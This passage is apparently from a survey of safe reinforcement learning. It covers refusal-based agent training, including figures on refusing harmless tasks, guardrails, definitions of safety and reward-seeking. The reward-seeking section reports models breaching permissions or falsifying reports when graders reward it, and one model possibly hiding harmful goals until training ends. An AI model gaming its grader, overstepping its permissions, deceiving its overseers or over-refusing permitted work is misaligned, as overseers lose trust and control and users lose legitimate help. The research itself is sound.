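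Agarwal and colleagues developed MOSAIC, a training method that treats refusal as one of the agent's possible actions. At each step, the agent writes a plan and decides whether to add a safety check, because checking every step would be slow. The check covers issues such as private data, permission changes and irreversible effects. The agent then uses a tool, gives its final answer or refuses to continue.

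Nobody labels the agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Instead, the agent makes four attempts at each training task, and a second language model, the judge, compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate attempt. The score of attempt $t_i$ is

$$\mathcal{R}(t_i) = \sum_{j \ne i} \mathcal{P}(t_i, t_j)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If attempt A beats the other three, B and C tie, and both beat D, the scores are 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Training then makes attempts like A more likely and attempts like D less likely. The full reward adds up to 2 points for correct formatting and deducts points for turns of more than 400 tokens. An 800-token turn loses 1 point, as much as losing one comparison.

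The judge therefore needs no fixed standard of safety, and the agent can still learn when all four attempts are acceptable. But the scores are only relative, so if all four attempts send a private file to a stranger, the least bad still earns 3 points.

Agarwal and colleagues trained four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on about 2,000 tasks and tested them on other benchmarks. The table shows results before and after training. The harm score measures how far an agent carries out harmful tasks. An injection is an instruction an attacker inserted into the user's prompt.

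| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.02 → 0.03 | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 31% → 26% |

Qwen2.5-7B became safer, but Phi-4 became more useful and less safe. MOSAIC seems to move each model towards a compromise that the judge prefers, which doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety. The results also vary between training runs. In six more runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, always below the untrained model's 0.18. But the share of harmful tasks it refused ranged from 75% to 94%, and the lowest figure is barely above the untrained model's 74%.

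When Agarwal and colleagues removed the safety check but kept the option to refuse, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 59% of harmful tasks, well outside the range of the other runs, so the check probably helped this model. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking ended up writing a separate check on only 0.1% of its turns and reasoned about safety as part of its ordinary reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that a check does not guarantee safe behaviour, because the agent may not act on what it has written.

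Some of the benefit doesn't require training. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused none of the harmful tasks without the MOSAIC instructions or the option to refuse. With both, it refused 92% of them, and its harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07. But it also refused 19% of the harmless tasks.

MOSAIC treats safety as the prevention of undesirable behaviour, but it leaves the judge to decide in each case what is undesirable. Unlike Thomas and colleagues' method, it does not limit the probability of getting a policy that misbehaves, and it makes safety part of the reward instead of a constraint. Refusal is a form of what Varshney calls "safe fail".

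### Replacing a dangerous action

An agent can cause harm by refusing to act. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle at high speed. They built a guardrail called ReGuard, a program that monitors another agent's actions and replaces the dangerous ones.

ReGuard defines failure by what happens in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget, and not by what the agent writes. A function ℓ measures how far a state is from failure and becomes negative once failure has occurred. In the driving task, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road. The guardrail learns to estimate

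$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

where z is the agent's text-based picture of its situation and $s_t$ the actual state at time t. V is the closest the agent will come to failure if it does its best to stay safe from now on. Suppose steering left now would keep the car at least 1 metre from every obstacle, while one more step straight ahead would make a collision unavoidable. The step itself causes no collision, but its value is negative, so ReGuard steers left instead.

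ReGuard defines safety as in the gas turbine case, as never entering a forbidden state, but uses distance to failure instead of the reward. It would fit Krasowski and colleagues' replacement category, except that it relies on a learned estimate, while their methods require a proof.

Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train ReGuard from a language model with only 1 billion parameters. In the driving simulator, it read a description of the car's position and the obstacles, then chose whether to steer left, right or go straight. The table shows its results when it controlled the car at every step.

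| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with exact knowledge of the state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two larger models had no training on this task, and newer ones may well drive better. The comparison mainly shows that a small model can learn a lot from the consequences of its actions. ReGuard was better at driving than at judging danger, since it recognised only 56% of the actions it then failed to recover from.

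In another test, the guardrails supervised a different model's driving and intervened only when they predicted trouble. A rival monitor stopped if it predicted that the next action would cause a failure. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Giving this monitor a good recovery policy hardly helped, because its warnings came too late for the policy to work.

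The other two tests are weaker evidence. In an online shop, the agent could remove up to five items to bring a basket under $50 before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight baskets, and the model ReGuard started from succeeded with five. In the last test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, and the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. But Pandya and colleagues had told ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so this tested only whether it could persuade the driver.

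ReGuard needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, and someone has to define failure in advance. That is easy for a collision or a budget but much harder for an insulting email or a contract with a bad clause. MOSAIC can in principle deal with all of these, but it depends on the judge's assessments. Neither method prevents unsafe actions during training, since ReGuard learned from simulated crashes and MOSAIC needs bad attempts to compare with better ones.

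### Whose accident?

An agent can do damage while it is learning, or it can learn undesirable behaviour and do the damage later. Research on safe exploration mostly concerns the first problem. Researchers often describe its aim as preventing accidental mistakes, though it isn't obvious what counts as an accident.

For an engineer, an accident is any unintended failure, a definition that covers most of AI safety. For the agent, an accident would be something it was trying to avoid. Preventing accidents in that sense only makes the agent more competent, and an agent with a harmful goal could pursue it without ever having an accident. If an accident is anything that earns a very low reward, every failure in an unfamiliar situation counts, and safe exploration becomes the general problem of coping with new situations.

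There are two kinds of exploration. An agent may gather information because it will earn more reward in the same episode, as when the coffee robot looks round a corner before turning. Or it may try something that will probably reduce its reward now so that it can do better in later episodes, as with the random actions in ε-greedy. Training for reward within an episode encourages the first kind, but designers have to add the second deliberately. Methods for safe exploration mostly try to limit the losses from the second kind.

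Exploration across episodes also determines which faults training can correct. Some experience makes an agent better at pursuing the goal it already has, while other experience shows that the goal is wrong. Suppose a coding agent has learned to make software pass its tests, whether or not the software works. If it trains only on tasks with perfect tests, it will become a better programmer, but nothing will correct its goal. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a similar argument about language models: the reward can judge only the motivations that exploration brings out. (A motivation here is a feature of the model that shapes its behaviour in many situations, not a feeling.)

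Some researchers object to redefining safe exploration in this way, arguing that the term already has a useful engineering meaning. The engineers of a self-driving car, for example, know what a collision is and can use that knowledge to prevent one during training. Saunders and colleagues' blocker did this for Atari games. Others point out that people learn without episodes and that future agents may too. The distinction would still apply to such agents, because training would encourage some exploration and designers would have to add the rest.

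Another suggestion is to judge a learner by its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. If a catastrophe reduces the reward enough, an agent with low regret has to avoid catastrophes while it learns. Regret describes harm during training elegantly, but it doesn't help with undesirable behaviour learned from training, because an agent that pursues the reward for its own sake could have very low regret.

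The objection about terminology is a good one. The term "safe exploration" is clearer if it refers only to preventing harm during learning, but undesirable behaviour that an agent learns then needs a separate test.

### An unsafe policy with a clean record

It is easy to show that a count of training errors can't be that test. Let $S_{\text{train}}$ be the set of states that occur in training, and suppose that two policies always act alike there:

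$$\pi_A(s) = \pi_B(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in S_{\text{train}}$$

Both policies then earn the same rewards and make the same errors in training, so if one has a cost rate of zero, the other does too. But this does not limit what either policy does in any other state.

Suppose policy A makes a coding agent respect its permissions, while policy B makes it do whatever it expects an automatic grader to reward. In 10,000 training tasks, the grader detects and penalises every breach of permissions, and the agent commits none under either policy. It then does 10,000 real tasks, which are checked only for completion. If 2% of these are impossible without breaching permissions, the agent leaves those 200 tasks unfinished under policy A and breaches its permissions to finish them under policy B. A high-confidence test of the kind Thomas and colleagues propose would not reveal this difference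 if all its data came from tasks with the original grader.

Real agents learn goals that only look right in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines how such goals carry over to new situations, using more than 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar test environments. It found that conspicuous features of the environment strongly influenced which goal an agent pursued.

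Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for something like policy B in a language model. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model needn't cheat, and as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, it may look the same as a model that behaves well for other reasons.

To tell the two apart, they changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one style of programming and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. Their measure is the difference in how often the two copies use style f:

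$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

G is the grader, D is the other authority, and the subscripts show which style each prefers. If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Using two opposite copies cancels out any general preference for one style, and giving the authorities conflicting preferences shows which one the model follows.

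They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The gap stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient.

Programming style is harmless, but Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended heavily, and much more than the early version's, on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task at any cost.

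The measure seems to detect what it should. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its rewards, the model's grader gap on one style rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap rose much less in a second model that had learned such exploits less thoroughly. However, the o3 results come from a single training run, and the beliefs were artificial. Højmark and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency that ordinary scores may not reveal, but they do not show that the run was free of recorded errors.

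The LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project for a training course, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes reward-seeking.

Researchers don't yet know what determines which traits an agent learns in training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One of its predictions is that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

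A simple example shows why this is plausible. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 training attempts and can earn reward either by a trick that works on one kind of task or by working out what the grader wants. If all the tasks are of one kind, training can reward either strategy up to 1,000 times. If there are ten kinds in equal numbers, training can reward each trick at most 100 times, but it can still reward working out what the grader wants up to 1,000 times. Varied training is the usual remedy for an agent that is fragile in new conditions, so it would be awkward if it also favoured working out what the grader wants. But doing what the developers intended also works on all ten kinds of task if the rewards are accurate, so variety alone doesn't determine which of these two general strategies the agent learns.

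A model might also behave well in training because it expects training to change it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that a bad action could become more likely later if training reinforced it. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. But a model with a harmful goal could use the same reasoning and hide that goal by behaving perfectly until training was over.

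Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking during training as well as after deployment. Their method makes this possible, but it requires two specially trained copies of the model for each comparison and tests only behaviour that someone has thought to ask about.

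## One delivery task judged by every definition

Researchers have tested these definitions of safety on tasks as different as a chemical tank and a language model, so their results are hard to compare. An invented task makes this easier. Suppose a coffee robot can take any of five routes and knows exactly what can happen on each:

| Route | Return | Harm | Can the robot go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
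| A | 6 | None | Yes |
| B | 10, or 0 if the robot breaks | 5% chance that the robot breaks | Not if it breaks |
| C | 12 or 4, equally likely | None | Yes |
| D | 9 | 10% chance of hitting a person, which the reward ignores | Yes |
| E | 8.5 | None | No, a door locks behind it |

The next table gives each route's score under seven rules. A dash means the rule excludes the route. The last three rules select the route with the highest expected return among those that remain.

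| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected return | 6 | 9.5 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | B |
| Highest mean minus half the variance | 6 | 7.1 | 0 | 9 | 8.5 | D |
| Highest worst-case return | 6 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 8.5 | D |
| Robustness to a breakage chance between 0.01 and 0.40 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | D |
| Reversibility: the robot can always go back | 6 | – | 8 | 9 | – | D |
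| No breakage or injury | 6 | – | 8 | – | 8.5 | E |
| Probability of breakage or injury at most 0.05 | 6 | 9.5 | 8 | – | 8.5 | B |

Route B has an expected return of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 × 10² = 4.75, so subtracting half the variance leaves about 7.1. The robustness rule applies when only the range of B's breakage chance is known. It uses the highest value in that range, which gives an expected return of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

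Four of the seven rules select D, which would hit about 100 people in 1,000 deliveries. Three of them select it because they depend only on the return, which doesn't include the injuries. Ray and colleagues reject such measures for conflating task performance with safety. The designer could correct this by deducting points for each injury. The worst-case rule would then select E if the penalty was more than 0.5 points, the variance rule if it was more than about 2.4, and the robustness rule if it was more than 5.

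Under the reversibility definition, the robot chooses D for a different reason. The definition excludes E because of a locked door that harms nobody, and it allows D because the robot can drive home after hitting someone. Adding a penalty for injuries wouldn't make the robot choose E, but a penalty of more than 10 points would make it switch to C. What the definition allows also depends on how certain the return has to be. Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose a safety level, and at 0.95 the robot could take B.

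The cap of 0.05 allows B, with about 50 breakages in 1,000 deliveries. A high-confidence test would rarely approve B, because its true breakage rate is right at the limit. Whether 50 broken robots are acceptable depends on how much harm each breakage does. Forbidding all breakages lowers the expected return by one point per delivery, or 1,000 points in total, so it is worthwhile if each breakage does more than 20 points of harm on top of the lost coffee. Yang argues that safety isn't absolute and that its definition should depend on how much risk is acceptable in each case. A single cap can't account for differences in harm. If B had the same returns but a 5% chance of injuring someone instead of breaking the robot, the rule would still select it. Separate caps for breakage and injury would solve this.

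### How the definitions connect

The last two rules in the table are the same rule with different limits. Geibel and Wysotzki showed that an agent's risk equals its expected total cost if entering an error state costs 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost. A limit on expected cost, as in Safety Gym, then becomes a limit on risk. Because costs are never negative, a limit of zero means the agent must never enter an error state, which is the requirement for the gas turbine.

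The equality fails if an agent can make several errors in one episode. Wachi and colleagues prove that a limit on the expected number of errors is then stricter than the same limit on the probability of making any. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with humanoid and flying robots, uses this to turn a limit on probability into a limit on cost. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and at most 5% of episodes may include an unsafe step. Each unsafe step has a cost of 0.9995, each safe step has a cost of −0.0005, and the average total must be zero or less. An episode with no unsafe steps totals −0.05 and one with a single unsafe step totals 0.95, so the average is zero when 5% of episodes have one unsafe step. The cost limit is stricter than it needs to be, because a robot with three unsafe steps in 4% of its episodes would fail it despite meeting the limit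 on probability.

Discounting makes a cost limit looser for late accidents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that if an agent can have only one accident, its expected discounted cost is

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, P(\text{accident by step } h)$$

The right-hand side is the probability that an accident happens before the agent stops, if the agent stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. When γ is 0.99, an accident at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. Geibel and Wysotzki avoid this by not discounting risk.

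Other definitions are harder to express as a limit on cost. Wachi and colleagues mention limiting the variance of the return and requiring that an agent can get home, but leave both out of their proofs. A designer who knew every trap could label the traps as error states, and reversibility would then become a rule against entering those states. In the delivery task, the labels would cover the broken robot and the locked door but not the injured person.

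Robustness can be combined with any of these limits. If the robot must keep the probability of harm at or below 0.05 whatever B's true breakage chance is, it has to allow for a chance of 0.40, so it rejects B and takes E.

### Finding out by trial

Now suppose the robot knows none of these probabilities and has to learn them by making deliveries. If a route's harm rate is p, the chance of n deliveries in a row without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01, the robot needs enough harmless deliveries to make such a run unlikely at a rate of 0.01:

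$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.07$$

The robot therefore needs 299 deliveries without an accident. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a guide to product testing, uses the same example and warns against the common-sense answer of 100 trials, which gives only about 63% confidence. To show a harm rate below 0.001, the robot would need 2,995 deliveries without an accident.

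Route B would almost certainly fail this test, because the robot breaks once in 20 deliveries on average. On D, it hits somebody after an average of ten deliveries. The robot discovers these dangers by having the accidents, so even if one accident is enough to rule out a route, rejecting both leaves one robot broken and one person injured. Showing that A, C and E are safe enough takes another 897 deliveries.

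The calculation also assumes that the robot's policy stays the same. If the robot switches to a new route after 200 harmless deliveries, the count has to start again from zero.

### Is safe training impossible without prior knowledge?

Yang claims that nobody can ensure safety during training without prior knowledge. García and Fernández had earlier said much the same about high-risk environments. An agent that explores at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable, and by then it may have caused harm.

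*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) uses the "Heaven or Hell problem" to illustrate the difficulty. An agent has two actions, one with an unlimited reward and the other with an unlimited loss, and it can't tell which is which. The coffee robot would face a similar problem in front of two identical doors, one leading to an office and the other to a flight of stairs. However good its algorithm, its first choice is a guess, with a 50% chance of sending it down the stairs.

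Yang's claim is too strong if taken literally. A more accurate claim is that without prior knowledge, no agent can be sure of both learning its task and avoiding harm in every possible environment. A robot that never moves may harm nobody, but it learns nothing about the doors. A robot in an empty padded room can safely try anything. In either case, somebody has to know that standing still is safe or that the room is padded.

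*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a related, more pessimistic result about agents that are certain to behave optimally in the long run in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that something it has stopped trying would now work better. If it repeatedly gets the chance to do something with at least a 1% risk of destroying it, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has any way to destroy itself. The proof assumes the agent can't find a way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, since it could then stop exploring.

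The theorem is less worrying for a coffee robot than it sounds, because the robot doesn't need to be optimal in every conceivable world. Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control.

Researchers have found several other assumptions that make safe learning possible.

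Some safety guarantees require a safe policy to fall back on. Wendl and colleagues assume that their fallback policy meets the cost limit in every model of the world that the agent initially considers plausible. They also assume known limits on how sharply the costs, rewards and results of actions can change between similar situations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that its initial policies meet the limit with some room to spare. New data can only rule out models, so those policies remain acceptable and the agent always has something safe to do. Both guarantees hold only with high probability. The chance of failure can also add up over repeated updates. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the guarantee for T updates holds with a probability of at least 1 − Tδ, so δ can be at most 0.0005 to ensure 95% over 100 updates.

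An emergency stop can take the place of a fallback policy. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that estimates the cost of an action, μ, and a margin of error, Γ. It may take the action only if

$$\mu(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a) \le b$$

where b is the current limit. If b is 0.4 and the estimated cost is 0.2, the agent can act with a margin of 0.1 but not with one of 0.3. When no action qualifies, it uses the emergency stop, goes back to the start and receives a penalty, which teaches it to avoid getting into the same situation. Their agents broke no safety limits during training in a grid world or in Safety Gym.

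Wendl and colleagues call this assumption restrictive, because the emergency stop can in effect stop time in any state. A coffee robot in a corridor might have such a stop, but a helicopter doesn't. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) assumes instead that nobody can interrupt the agent before the task ends. The agent then needs a policy that keeps it safe indefinitely, and every policy it uses while learning has to be safe.

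Another approach assumes that similar situations have similar results. Liaw and Plaut's agent can either follow an existing policy or do nothing, which always earns zero. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward can fall by at most L for each unit of distance from them. If the reward is 1 in a familiar corridor and L is 0.5, the reward can't be below 0 two units away or below −2 six units away. The agent can therefore limit its possible loss in advance by experimenting only within a certain distance of familiar situations, where its mistakes may be harmful but not catastrophic. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee good results if every situation is very unfamiliar. When the agent does nothing, it also doesn't learn what would have happened if it had followed the policy.

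An agent can also ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period, which is the product of the chances at each step. This is a demanding standard. A robot with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each delivery has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them. They assume that a mentor's advice for one situation also works reasonably well in similar ones:

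$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, and $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do in situation x. The left-hand side is the difference in that chance between using the mentor's advice for the current situation and using the advice for another situation, x′.

Even this isn't enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a family simple enough to learn, the agent can eventually avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

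Finally, an agent can gain its knowledge where its mistakes do no harm. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) first train a "guide" in a laboratory or simulator. The guide learns about costs but not about the eventual task. It then helps a second agent, the student, learn the real task, taking over while the student is still unreliable. Yang and colleagues prove that any policy safe in the laboratory is also safe in the real task, provided that the possible actions and expected costs are the same and the laboratory's cost limit is at least as strict as the real task's. For a coffee robot, this would require simulated people who move like real ones.

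Some researchers aim to reduce harm rather than eliminate it. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* allows violations during an initial phase, and the upper bound on the length of that phase grows with the square of the number of states. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) notes that most methods assume prior knowledge, known constraints or expert guidance. Its own method can start before any of the environment has been explored, but as its title suggests, it aims for safer learning rather than perfect safety.

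Yang's claim is therefore broadly right, though an agent may need to know only one safe policy and roughly how quickly conditions become dangerous. But an agent often can't check these assumptions safely. To find out whether rewards fall no faster than L, it would have to go to unfamiliar places, where a wrong value of L could be disastrous.

### What each definition requires

The following table compares the definitions in their standard forms.

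| Definition | What must someone know beforehand? | Does it cover every training step? | Is harm separate from reward? | What happens after an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low variance or a good worst case | How far the return can vary | No | No | It counts only if it affects the return |
| Low risk of an error state | Which states are errors, and how much risk is acceptable | Not in Geibel and Wysotzki's version | Yes | The episode ends |
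| Never entering a forbidden state | What is forbidden, plus a model or a safe backup policy | Yes | Usually, but not for the turbine | The guarantee has failed |
| Reversible mistakes | How actions are likely to work | Yes, but only up to a chosen probability | Yes, but only getting stuck counts as harm | The agent goes back |
| High-confidence test | What behaviour is undesirable, plus relevant data | No, only new policies that pass | Yes | A bad policy may stay in use until someone notices |
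| Robustness | Which conditions are possible | Only if the agent uses a robust policy from the start | No | Nothing specific |
| Limited expected cost | What counts as harm, and how much is acceptable | Only with extra assumptions | Yes | The agent carries on, with less of its budget left |

Whether a definition covers training often depends on the algorithm. In Wachi and colleagues' survey, only one of the algorithms that learn by acting under a limit on average total cost has a guarantee for the training period. Of the eight listed for a fixed limit that must hold with certainty at every step, seven have one. They regard learning from existing records as inherently safe because the agent doesn't act while it learns. However, collecting those records can be risky, as it was for the simulated patient who was given random insulin doses for months.

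Keeping harm separate from reward helps only if the designer has thought of the harm. It also doesn't reveal undesirable behaviour that an agent learns in training but shows only later.

Most of the definitions barely cover what should happen after an error. In the delivery task, the return and the probability of breakage are the same whether the robot breaks down with its brakes on or rolls backwards into a queue of people. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) includes this in its definition by requiring that the system always be operating safely, changing its behaviour safely, or moving safely into a fail-safe state with limited functions. For a learning agent, every policy update is a change in behaviour, so somebody has to show that it creates no new hazards. The move to a fail-safe state can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that can no longer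 cope may still need to keep control until it has slowed down enough for a person to take over.

Bragg and Habli also warn that strict limits on learning might prevent an agent from discovering the safest way to act. The delivery task shows a milder version of this problem. If the robot knows only that A is harmless and is never allowed to risk harm, it will stay on A, with a return of 6, and never find out that E is equally harmless and has a return of 8.5.
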